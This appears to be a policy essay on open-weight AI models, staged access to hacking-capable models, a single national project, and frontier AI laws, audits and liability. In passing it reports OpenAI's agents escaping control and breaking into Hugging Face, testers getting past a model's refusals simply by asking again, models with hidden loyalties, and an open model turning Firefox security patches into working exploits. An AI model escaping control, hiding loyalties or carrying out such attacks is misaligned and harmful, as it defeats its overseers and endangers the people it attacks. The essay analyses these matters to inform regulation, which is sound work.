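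The supply of open models is not guaranteed either. Companies choose to give away these very expensive models, and they can stop. Alibaba has published many of its models but withheld the weights of its larger Qwen 4 model. Most of the best open models also come from China, so an American newspaper that relies on them to investigate its own government depends on decisions made in Beijing and Hangzhou. Researchers can at least check published weights for a secret loyalty, though they might miss a well-hidden one.

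### Free weights on unequal computers

Even a free model needs a computer to run on. Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). At one byte per parameter, the model takes up 2.8 terabytes. Nvidia's Rubin chip has 288 gigabytes of fast memory, so just holding the model would take ten of these chips, equipment that hardly any newspapers own.

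They can rent it, and the price of a single task is low. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, compared the costs of the open-weight GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 on hacking tasks that both models solved every time. At advertised prices, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. If checking a suspicious government contract cost the same as one of these tasks on GLM-5.2, a newspaper with $10,000 could check about 1,600 contracts. A ministry with $100 million could use the same open-weight model to run about 16 million such tasks, enough to look into every household in a large city several times.

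Open weights therefore most help people who need to do a limited amount of work well, such as a defence lawyer or an investigative reporter. They are much less help to anyone trying to compete with a government or a giant company on volume. Smaller models will help somewhat. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that models able to run on a home computer matched the frontier within a year. But with task lengths doubling every four months, frontier models would by then be handling tasks eight times as long.

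Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, part of an essay against building superintelligence, doubts that open models would do much to spread power. It points out that Microsoft, Apple and Google still dominate operating systems although free alternatives have existed for decades. Free software has allowed many companies to start, and Linux, a free operating system, runs most of the world's web servers. But many of those servers belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which partly supports the sceptical view.

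### Hackers, hospitals and pathogens

The features that make an open model useful to a journalist also make it useful to a criminal, and the developer cannot cut the criminal off. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests gives little protection because, according to AISI, people with the weights can often reverse that training easily. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers simply asked again.

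Open models still trail closed ones in hacking. In July 2026, UK AISI put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI's October estimate for the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) illustrates the lag with a test on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3, an open model, reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best closed models on sale. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company would be harder to break into.

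An attacker does not always need the best model. When Firefox's developers fix a security flaw, they publish the corrected code before every user has received the update, so anyone can compare the old and new code to work out what was wrong. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working attacks that required only one click from the victim. It did this for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each.

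Defenders use open models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the risk research group SaferAI, thinks this is overstated, because criminals can change their tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Delangue is right about software companies with good engineers, which can repair a flaw on the day they learn of it, but Papadatos is right about hospitals, which may run equipment that nobody has updated in years.

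The argument that defenders benefit as much as attackers is much weaker in biology. A model that finds a software flaw can usually help fix it, but protecting people from a virus designed with a model's help may require a vaccine, which takes months even when everything goes well. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested. It did not check whether the answers were accurate, so the finding does not show that anyone could use them to make a weapon. It does suggest that developers should prioritize withholding the weights of models with dangerous biological abilities, or leave the most dangerous material out of training. Under such a narrow rule, lawyers and journalists would still have nearly everything they need.

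One country could not enforce a ban on open models alone. An American law could stop Amazon from publishing Ergo's successor, but Moonshot could still publish Kimi's. According to The Next Web, even the White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models have so far left out open ones.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor would mostly let AI capabilities spread while building resilience, a society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. They argue that the best place to stop misuse is usually downstream of the model. A model asked to write a friendly email cannot determine whether it is for marketing or fraud, but the recipient's email system can check the sender and the links. They also fear that licensing would create dependence on a few companies, which their approach would avoid.

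Resilience is attractive for democracy because it does not require anyone to decide who deserves access. Safer software protects election offices from a foreign government, a criminal gang or their own president. It would also still work after a model leaks, when no access rule would.

The weakness of relying on resilience is that it takes time to build. Election offices and hospitals need money and staff to repair their systems, and until they do, they are exposed to whatever models are already public. AISI describes the lag of open models as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed models can prepare. A temporary restriction can therefore support resilience. If nobody uses the time to make repairs, the restriction only postpones an attack and gives the companies or officials who imposed it a good excuse to extend it.

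### Who got Mythos and Astra first

Anthropic and OpenAI both used this window in 2026 to give selected organisations their strongest hacking capabilities first, a practice known as staged access.

Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April with the model Claude Mythos Preview. The named launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. By June, the partners had found over 10,000 serious security flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 organisations that met its security requirements.

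OpenAI divided access to GPT-6 Astra in a similar way. Most customers got a model that refuses advanced hacking requests, while a small group of "alpha testers" got the full capabilities. Fortune (2026) reported that this group included the American government and companies responsible for critical infrastructure, and that OpenAI declined to name them. OpenAI planned to widen access through its Daybreak Blue programme, which OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes as one of two tiers for approved defenders.

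| | Claude Mythos | GPT-6 Astra's full hacking capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the users | Anthropic, and later also the US government | OpenAI |
| Main criterion | Maintains important software and meets security requirements | Protects critical infrastructure |
| Are the users public? | The main launch partners are | No |
| Right of appeal in law | None specific to AI | None specific to AI |

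The US government gained more say in the summer over who could use Mythos. After export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5, the company restored it, with the government's approval, only to a set of American organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. A European hospital network that wanted the model would have needed approval from both Anthropic and a foreign government.

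An organisation that either company rejects can ask that company to reconsider. If the company refuses, the organisation has few options, because no American statute gives anyone a right to use a frontier model.

The 10,000 flaws are strong evidence that staged access can make people safer. Had Anthropic put Mythos Preview on general sale in April, criminals could have looked for the same flaws on the same day. The criteria are sensible for their purpose, but they favour large, established organisations and leave out most of the people who scrutinise the powerful. None of the launch partners is a court, a newspaper or a legislature. OpenAI's trusted access programme forbids users from testing other people's systems without the owner's explicit authorisation. This rule stops criminals, but it also stops a reporter who suspects that a government app is spying on people from testing the app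 unless the government agrees.

A better version would keep the head start but limit it. The company could publish its criteria and, after a delay, the names of the users. An outside panel could hear appeals within two weeks and reserve some places for election offices, small hospitals and public-interest researchers. The restriction could also end automatically once an open model has caught up, because criminals could then get the same capabilities from that model.

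### One national project or several

Some people want to reduce the number of leading developers to one. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AI with general human abilities. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) discusses this recommendation and similar ideas from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher.

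The case for a single project is stronger than its critics often admit, partly because it would give spies fewer targets. If a foreign service has a 5% chance (an illustrative figure) each year of stealing the weights from each of six developers, it has about a 26% chance of stealing from at least one of them (1 − 0.95⁶). A single project with the same security would face only a 5% risk, and an army could guard it better than a company can.

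A single project could also be more careful. Anthropic no longer promises to pause if a rival is close behind. If the American companies merged, the new project would have a lead over everyone else and could use three months of that lead for safety tests. It could bring together the best safety researchers, who now keep secrets from one another, and it would answer to an elected government rather than to company boards. Supporters also believe that some country will develop superintelligence anyway, and that it should be a democracy.

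Each of these advantages has a weakness. Every hostile spy would target the one project, and a successful theft would take everything. If the risk of theft rose from 5% to 26%, the security advantage would disappear. Careful use of a lead also depends on the government wanting to be careful, but the usual argument for the project is that China must not win.

Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions behind a national race to superintelligence and argue that those assumptions make racing a mistake. Suppose superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, perhaps by making an enemy's nuclear weapons useless. China would then have good reason to attack American data centres before the project finished, unless it failed to understand the danger, did not know about the project, or expected to win the race itself. Losing control of such a powerful system would also be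 catastrophic. If the project survived both dangers, its leaders would quickly and secretly gain power at home that no court or legislature could match.

They conclude from this that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer to hold back as long as the other does. The invented scores below show how good each outcome would be for the United States.

| | China holds back | China races |
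|---|---|---|
| The United States holds back | 4 | 0 |
| The United States races | 3 | 1 |

If p is the probability that China holds back, holding back is worth 4p to the United States on average, and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1. Holding back is therefore better when p is above one half, and inspections help by making each side more confident that the other is holding back. If racing alone were worth more than mutual restraint, say 5 instead of 3, the situation would be a prisoner's dilemma, and racing would be better whatever China did.

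So the argument depends on whether winning the race alone is worse than nobody racing. Someone who trusts the American government with superintelligence will give that outcome a 5, but the history of how democracies have used emergency powers suggests that this is too trusting. Katzke and Futerman's claim that inspectors could easily distinguish a superintelligence project from civilian AI is a weaker step, because the most capable models in 2026 are commercial products that write software and answer customers' questions, and the same data centres could train their successors.

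The danger of a takeover is probably the best reason to keep several projects. With six developers, there are more executives who might be tempted to seize power than with one, but a plotter at any of them would face five others with comparable models. In a single project, a plotter would need only the cooperation or ignorance of the people inside. Forethought worries about government mergers for this reason. Barak, who works at OpenAI and so has some stake in the question, argues that we may not be able to reach a decentralised future by centralised means, much as violent revolutions often end in authoritarian rule.

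For now, several projects under common safety rules look better than a single merged project. The government could provide some of the benefits of a merger while keeping the companies separate, for example by helping each one guard its model weights and by permitting them to share safety research. The companies would still be racing each other, which is the most serious drawback of keeping them separate.

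### What it would take to spread superintelligence

Separate projects will not stay level by themselves if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose one company is three months ahead of another and its newest model doubles the speed of its research. Over the next six months, it does work that would have taken a year at the old pace, while its rival does six months' worth. Its lead grows from three months to nine, measured at the old pace, and its next model may widen the lead again. An open model that trails by four months today could soon be too far behind to catch up.

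Giving everyone superintelligence would require preventing this. Capabilities would have to advance slowly, and each developer would have to share one generation of models before starting to build the next. A developer that broke the rule would have a strong chance of keeping its lead permanently, so inspectors would need to watch the large data centres, and someone would need the power to shut them down. China and other countries would have to accept the same system. A ban on superintelligence would require roughly the same system, and it would raise the same question of who controls the inspectors. Wide access would also give superintelligence to anyone who wanted to build weapons with it.

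For this reason, Keep The Future Human treats a ban on superintelligence as the first step against concentrated power. It would then have companies and public bodies build and spread what it calls Tool AI, systems that may be powerful but stay under human control. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the premise because they doubt that AI will suddenly pull away like this. The record so far gives them some support, since the lag is only three months, but a runaway lead would begin with models that companies have not released.

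### Publicly funded models and computers

Public AI means publicly funded models or computing services that serve the public instead of shareholders. Keep The Future Human suggests AI developed by governments under democratic oversight, or by nonprofits similar to Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. It also proposes a government programme, on the scale of the Apollo missions, to create secure software and AI systems with an off switch that provably works. Such a programme would make society more resilient even if it never trained a leading model.

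Existing public projects are small. In September 2025, two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model whose largest version has 70 billion parameters, a fortieth as many as Kimi K3. In 2023, an American task force recommended that Congress spend $2.6 billion over six years on a National AI Research Resource, which would give researchers computing time and data. The National Science Foundation began a much smaller pilot the following year. The European Commission announced a larger project in February 2025, a €20 billion fund for very large AI data centres.

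| Plan | Who announced it | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Research Resource (recommended) | A US federal task force, 2023 | $2.6 billion over six years |
| Large AI data centres in Europe | The European Commission, 2025 | €20 billion |
| Stargate, a private data centre project | OpenAI and its partners, 2025 | $500 billion over four years |

Stargate's planned annual budget is about 290 times that of the American public plan. These are announced figures, and actual spending may differ, but not plausibly by enough to close the gap. A public developer with the public plan's budget could not compete at the frontier.

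If companies continue to publish good open models, a public service could run these rather than train its own. Courts, universities, local newspapers and legislators could use the service without needing their own chips. The American plan comes to about $433 million a year, which would pay for about 70 million tasks at the $6.12 that GLM-5.2 cost per task in AISI's tests. That would be a lot of help to people who want to check the government's work, even if ministries and large companies could do far more. It would also be sensible to keep a team that can train models, in case companies stop publishing their weights.

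Public money brings political control. A president could cut off a university that criticised him, or officials could give computing time to friendly researchers. Congress could reduce this danger by funding the service for several years at a time and having independent panels allocate its computing time, as some countries do for research grants and public broadcasting. Surveillance is harder to prevent. A reporter who uses a government computer to investigate a minister may reveal the investigation to the minister's colleagues, so she would be safer running an open model on her newspaper's own machines, even if the model is smaller. Public funds could help pay for those machines too.

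## Disclosure duties, independent audits and liability

A newspaper with a good AI model can check a government contract, but it cannot find out what a developer learned from testing an unreleased model. Only the developer knows that, unless a law requires it to disclose the results. Some laws now let companies build and release models without asking permission, but require them to publish how they handle danger and to report serious accidents. A few proposals would also require companies to give outside auditors access.

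California passed SB 53, which MultiState (2025) called the first American law to regulate the companies that build AI models instead of the businesses that use them. New York and Illinois followed with similar laws, and the European Union has its own rules. Congress has not passed a similar law, but a House bill, the FRONTIER Act, sets out every stage from publication to court review, so it is the clearest example of how such a system could work.

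### One model under the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the bill. It puts the most duties on companies that, over the previous three years, took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

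The company must already have filed a statement with the Commerce Department naming its main owners. This is a registration rather than a licence, because the bill doesn't let officials reject a complete statement. The company must also have published a safety framework that explains which abilities it considers dangerous, how it tests for them and how it protects the model's weights. It must publish its reasons for any major change to the framework within 30 days. Under this rule, Anthropic could still have dropped its pledge to pause, but officials would also set minimum requirements for all frameworks.

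The company must publish a report with the results of its risk assessments by the day the model goes on sale. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must explain each redaction and send officials the full version.

An outside auditor checks each year whether the company followed its own framework, but a company with a weak framework could pass easily. The biggest companies must therefore also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. The verifier may see unredacted records, question staff and examine models that the company uses only internally. It reports to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months, so the company cannot soften the report first.

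The bill defines a model as "good enough" if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Whether they do is partly a political judgement. Two honest verifiers could agree that a model has a one in 10,000 chance of helping to cause an epidemic and still disagree about whether faster drug research justifies that risk. Under the bill, a private firm hired by the developer would judge this first.

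The company must tell the Commerce Department about a critical incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has happened. It must tell the police about an imminent risk of death or serious injury within 24 hours. OpenAI's loss of control over its agents in July would probably have counted as a critical incident. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that the agents were its own, so its report would have been due on 23 July, a week after Hugging Face told the public.

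The deadline would have helped more with incidents that nobody outside the company had noticed. But the reports are confidential, and the public would get only an annual summary without names, starting in 2028. The reporting rules also do not require the company to warn the victim, so if an agent had broken into a government's health records, officials there might still have to wait for someone in Washington to tell them.

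If the verifier decides the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. The secretary can then suspend the model's sale, development or internal use. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the limits on this power. A provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the secretary can renew a final order only by making a new finding. The company can demand a quick hearing at which the secretary must justify the order. It can then challenge the order in the federal district court in Washington and appeal to the D.C. Circuit. Congress receives a copy of every order.

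This deals with several of the problems with licensing. A model stays on sale unless the secretary acts and can defend the decision, so the secretary cannot keep it off the market by doing nothing. The bill would also make this process the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, which would prevent some of the informal control of summer 2026. A president could still cite another ground, as the government did when it used export controls against Anthropic. The last appeal before the Supreme Court would also go to the court that upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk.

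Unusually, the bill would let officials raise its 10^26 compute threshold but not lower it. A president therefore could not lower the threshold to bring a critic's company under the law, but a developer that learned to build an equally dangerous model with less computation might escape it.

### What counts as a catastrophe

The U.S. House of Representatives text defines a catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a weapon, a crime that the model commits without real human oversight, or a model that escapes control. SB 53 uses a very similar definition.

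Hardly any of the political dangers of AI fit this definition. A chatbot that slants its answers before an election, for example, does not injure anyone. A chief executive who builds a secret loyalty into a model would not have to report it as a model that deceives its developer, because the executive is the developer and the model is doing what the executive wanted. The bill also excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government", so a president's aides could use a model to prepare lawsuits against the opposition without creating a risk that the company must assess.

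Legislators who want audits to protect democracy should explicitly require auditors to check for secret loyalties in a model and for unrecorded use of it by the company's executives. An auditor looking for other things might find a secret loyalty, but could also miss it. This requirement would add little cost, since the auditor would already be inside the company with access to its records.

The EU's AI Act is broader. It defines systemic risk to include harm to fundamental rights and to "society as a whole", and serious incidents to include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. These phrases could cover a slanted chatbot, but they are vague and would give the officials who interpret them a lot of discretion over political speech.

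### The laws compared

| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Who enforces it | Maximum fine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report incidents within 15 days | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
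| SB 813 and AB 1405 (California) | Organisations that verify or audit AI | Meet standards of independence; AB 1405 sets up a registry of auditors | State agencies | None for a developer that declines to use a verifier under SB 813 | SB 813 on 1 January 2027 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Frontier developers earning over $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 1 January 2027 |
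| AI Act (EU), rules for general-purpose models | All providers, with extra duties usually starting above 10^25 operations | Document the model; for the largest, test for and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (US bill) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, in three tiers | Framework, audits and incident reports within 72 hours | US attorney general and participating state attorneys general | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | Not law |

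Rep. Lori Trahan's office named Illinois's SB 315, the New York law and SB 53 as closely related statutes that the July version of the FRONTIER Act was meant to override.

Late revisions weakened SB 53. Legislators cut the top fine from $10 million to $1 million and let companies keep their assessments of internally used models out of public view, according to a California Legislature analysis of the changes. An earlier version also required annual audits, which the final law does not. Those audits would have started only in 2030, because the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wanted to give the young auditing industry time to grow.

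How a disclosure law defines an incident matters as much as its reporting deadline. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts losing control of a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so California could have demanded a report only under a narrower clause about models that deceive their developers in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The FRONTIER Act improves on this by not requiring injury for loss of control.

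California's two newer laws regulate those who examine AI systems. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both in September 2026, CIO Dive reported. SB 813 sets up a voluntary scheme under which independent organisations assess AI models. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office says these organisations must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and stay independent of the companies they assess. A reckless developer can ignore the scheme, but it may still be useful because any later law that requires audits will need qualified people to do them.

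### When a fine is worth paying

A company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could face a maximum EU fine of

0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million.

Suppose the company could release its model 60 days early by skipping a test that the law requires, and that each extra day of sales would bring €8 million in profit (an invented figure). It would gain €480 million. If the fine were certain, skipping the test would lose it €120 million. But if the company thought it had only a 50% chance of being caught and fined the full amount, the expected fine would be €300 million, and it would come out €180 million ahead. In general, breaking the law pays when

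d × g > p × F

where d is the number of days gained, g is the profit per day, p is the probability of the fine and F is its size. Audits make p larger, so a modest fine with good auditors can deter a company better than a huge fine that nobody expects to pay.

The American fines are much smaller. The maximum for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million, which a company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about every 26 minutes. Under the FRONTIER Act, the fine grows by up to $1 million a day, but a company making an extra $8 million a day could treat that as a cost of doing business.

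The bill lets the attorney general ask a court to order compliance, and a company that defies a court order risks far more than a fixed fine. The European Commission can also order a company to restrict a model or take it off the market. These powers probably matter more than fines to a developer in a close race. They also need more supervision, because an official who can take a product off the market has a lot of leverage over the company. In the EU, the Court of Justice can review the Commission's decisions and cancel, reduce or increase its fines.

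### How auditors lose their independence

The developer usually chooses and pays the auditor. The FRONTIER Act forbids either to have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the annual auditor's payment depend on the findings. But an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to report findings the developer will like.

Financial auditors have long faced conflicts of interest. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five biggest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron and also sold it consulting services. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, more than half for work other than the audit. Enron's accounts were badly misleading, and both firms collapsed soon after the truth came out. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, required them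 to change the partner in charge every five years and created a public board to inspect their work.

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment, Esther Duflo and three other economists worked with the state regulator to assign auditors to some factories at random, pay them from a common fund and recheck some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the legal limit, and the factories polluted less. The effect might be smaller for AI, because measuring pollution is easier than judging whether a model is safe. Still, a public body could assign auditors to AI developers and pay them from a levy on the developers, which would give the auditors much less reason to please the companies they audit.

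Random assignment works poorly if there are only two qualified firms. After Andersen collapsed, four firms were left to audit nearly all large companies, and regulators had a strong reason not to put another out of business. An official who licenses AI verifiers would be in the same position. The FRONTIER Act requires the official to revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to be unsafe, unless the verifier had found the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. That would give verifiers a good incentive to be strict, but the official will be tempted to overlook a verifier's mistakes if losing it would leave three developers with no one to assess them. The bill also requires the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, to report each year on whether the market for verifiers is healthy and independent.

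A company can also weaken an audit by restricting access. During the annual audit, it may forbid note-taking and require the auditor to read everything on its premises. This helps protect secrets from theft, but an auditor who has to remember 3,000 pages of test logs will miss things. The bill is better on licensed verifiers because their reports must describe any significant limit on what they could see. Readers can then give an approval less weight if, for example, the verifier never saw the model's training records.

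### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An auditor who visits once a year mostly sees what the company has prepared. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. This could be considerably better, because an evaluator who is there when a test goes wrong can ask the engineer about it the next day, before anyone has agreed on an explanation.

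METR and Redwood Research found new flaws in their pilot review of OpenAI, which is probably the best public evidence that this kind of access works. But they had not checked OpenAI's fixes when they published, and an outside review is incomplete until it confirms that the problems it found are gone.

Since then, the White House accord has given six companies until 31 December to hire external auditors. That milestone is easy to meet, but an embedded evaluator's value depends on the contract, above all on whether the evaluator can publish findings the company dislikes and whether the company can then end the arrangement. A pledge lets the company decide both. The FRONTIER Act would give verifiers a legal right to the records and a duty to report to the government, and would make it illegal for a company to withdraw access.

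Evaluators who spend every day in one company may also come to think like its staff. Bank regulators who station examiners inside large banks have the same worry. Moving evaluators between companies every year or two would help, although each company would then have to trust people who had just learned its rivals' secrets.

### What a victim has to prove

Liability lets people who have been harmed sue for compensation without waiting for a regulator. This helps if the regulator is too friendly with the companies or afraid of the president. The Australian government gave up Robodebt only after one of the people it had billed took it to court. A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over internal documents that would otherwise stay secret.

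Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers and deletes its appointment records. The hospital sues the developer for negligence. It has to prove four things:

- The developer had a legal duty to take care, although the hospital may never have been its customer.
- The developer was careless compared with what a reasonable developer would have done.
- The carelessness caused the break-in.
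- The hospital suffered a loss that the law compensates, which is harder to show if nobody was hurt and nothing physical was damaged.

Carelessness is hard to prove while the industry has few agreed standards. Disclosure laws help because a lawyer can compare what the company did with the framework it published. Causation may be even harder to prove. If a criminal used the agent, the developer will argue that the criminal caused the harm. If nobody told the agent to attack, the hospital first has to find out whose agent it was, without access to the developer's records. The hospital might instead claim that the model was a defective product. It would then have to prove a defect rather than carelessness, but courts disagree about whether software is a product.

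Two federal bills would make some of these cases easier. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act and Trahan's CLAIM Act would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the agents' developers and operators. A clear right to sue would work well in cases like the Hugging Face break-in, because the victim was a company with good records and the agents' owner is known and rich.

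### Stolen elections and harm beyond a company's means

Political harm rarely has a victim who can sue. If a chatbot slants its answers and moves average opinion by half a point, no single voter can show that she would have voted differently, and US courts usually refuse to hear complaints about an injury that everyone shares equally. The losing candidate has a clearer injury but would have to prove that the slant decided the result. Even if the candidate won the case, money would not give voters the government they would have chosen, and the winner's term might end before the case did.

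Lawsuits are useless against a successful coup, since the people who took power would control the courts.

They also give companies too little reason to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm is

0.001 × $10 trillion = $10 billion.

If the company is worth $100 billion, that is the most it can lose. Its expected loss is therefore 0.001 × $100 billion, or $100 million, which is 1% of the expected harm. A company that cared only about its own money would refuse to spend $200 million on a safeguard that eliminated the danger, even though the benefit to everyone else would far exceed the cost.

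Compulsory insurance could narrow this gap, because an insurer would want to inspect the company before covering it. American nuclear power plants have to carry insurance and contribute to a common fund. But insurers have decades of data on reactors and almost none on frontier AI. Even for reactors, the law limits what the industry has to pay, so the public would bear the remaining costs of a very large disaster. Liability works best for harms that are common enough for insurers to price and small enough for companies to pay for. Society has to rely on preventing larger harms.

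### The case for one national law

AI companies and their trade groups want Congress to preempt, or override, state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports an estimate by the chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) that this would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on the association's own assumptions and covers all state AI laws, only a few of which concern frontier models, so it is little help in judging what SB 53 costs.

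The association's president, Matt Schruers, makes a better argument about consistency. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports his complaint that some online safety laws require companies to check users' ages while others restrict the information they would need to do it. He also thinks conflicting rules hurt small businesses most. Another argument for a single law is democratic accountability. A frontier model is usually the same product in every state, so California's legislature in effect writes rules for people in Texas who cannot vote for it, whereas Congress answers to voters in both states.

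These arguments are weaker for frontier safety laws than for most other AI laws. A company that has to report an incident within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York can obey both laws by reporting within 72 hours. The small businesses Schruers worries about do not train models using 10^26 operations.

### The case for letting states go further

Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, calls the states "laboratories of democracy" that can try different rules while Congress does nothing. His bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and let whistleblowers sue. A Utah House committee approved it without dissent. The White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" and considered the bill unfixable, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the Senate. Fiefia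 then beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, although voters may have had other reasons to prefer him.

The administration has also tried to weaken state laws without a vote in Congress. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Trump signed Executive Order 14365 that December. The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also cut off some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026, the FTC asked for comments on a policy statement that federal regulation overrides some state AI laws when they conflict with it.

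Alan Butler, who runs the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to cancel state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). He is probably right that an executive order cannot cancel a state law, but pressure can weaken one without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May while it faced lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department.

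State enforcement matters most when federal officials do not want to enforce the law. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general who opt in can receive incident reports and sue developers. But if the US attorney general sues over the same violations, the state's case has to stop, and it can resume only if the federal case is dismissed without a binding decision. A president who wanted to protect a friendly company could therefore block a state's case by having the attorney general file a weak one and settle it cheaply. Letting states object to a settlement before a judge approves it would make this much harder.

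### The federal bills in December 2026

Obernolte and Trahan's first version, a June draft called the Great American AI Act, would have suspended many state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter against it. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, called the draft the best federal framework yet for frontier safety but argued in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that it would do more harm than good because it would override so much state law.

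The FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July, is narrower. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in only three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and apply their general laws. Bullock now praised it as "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" in a statement published by Capitol Releases.

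Other supporters of regulation found gaps in the bill. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises it for omitting the June draft's protection for whistleblowers. Employees could report an incident in confidence but would have no new protection against being fired for it. This is the bill's worst omission, because auditors often need an insider to tell them where to look. Another post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, points out that the June draft authorised $100 million a year for its federal office and let it pay technical experts above the usual government scale. The new bill does neither. An office without money or engineers would have to rely on whatever the verifiers told it.

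Trahan is now rewriting the bill. On 19 November she published an outline under which federal law would set a minimum and states could keep stricter rules. She had not published the full text by the end of the month. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require audits when companies use AI systems to help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

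A federal minimum would preserve the states' freedom to experiment, but someone would have to decide which state laws are stricter than the federal one. Suppose a state sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 48 hours, but exempts models that companies use only internally, which the federal law covers. The simplest solution would be to compare each duty separately, which would keep the state's deadline but override its exemption.

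Several other bills would let officials intervene after a model has been built. Crowell & Moring reports that Representative Ted Lieu plans to push for an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to shut their systems down and let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophes. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, has won a seat in the House and wants federal safety standards with independent verification.

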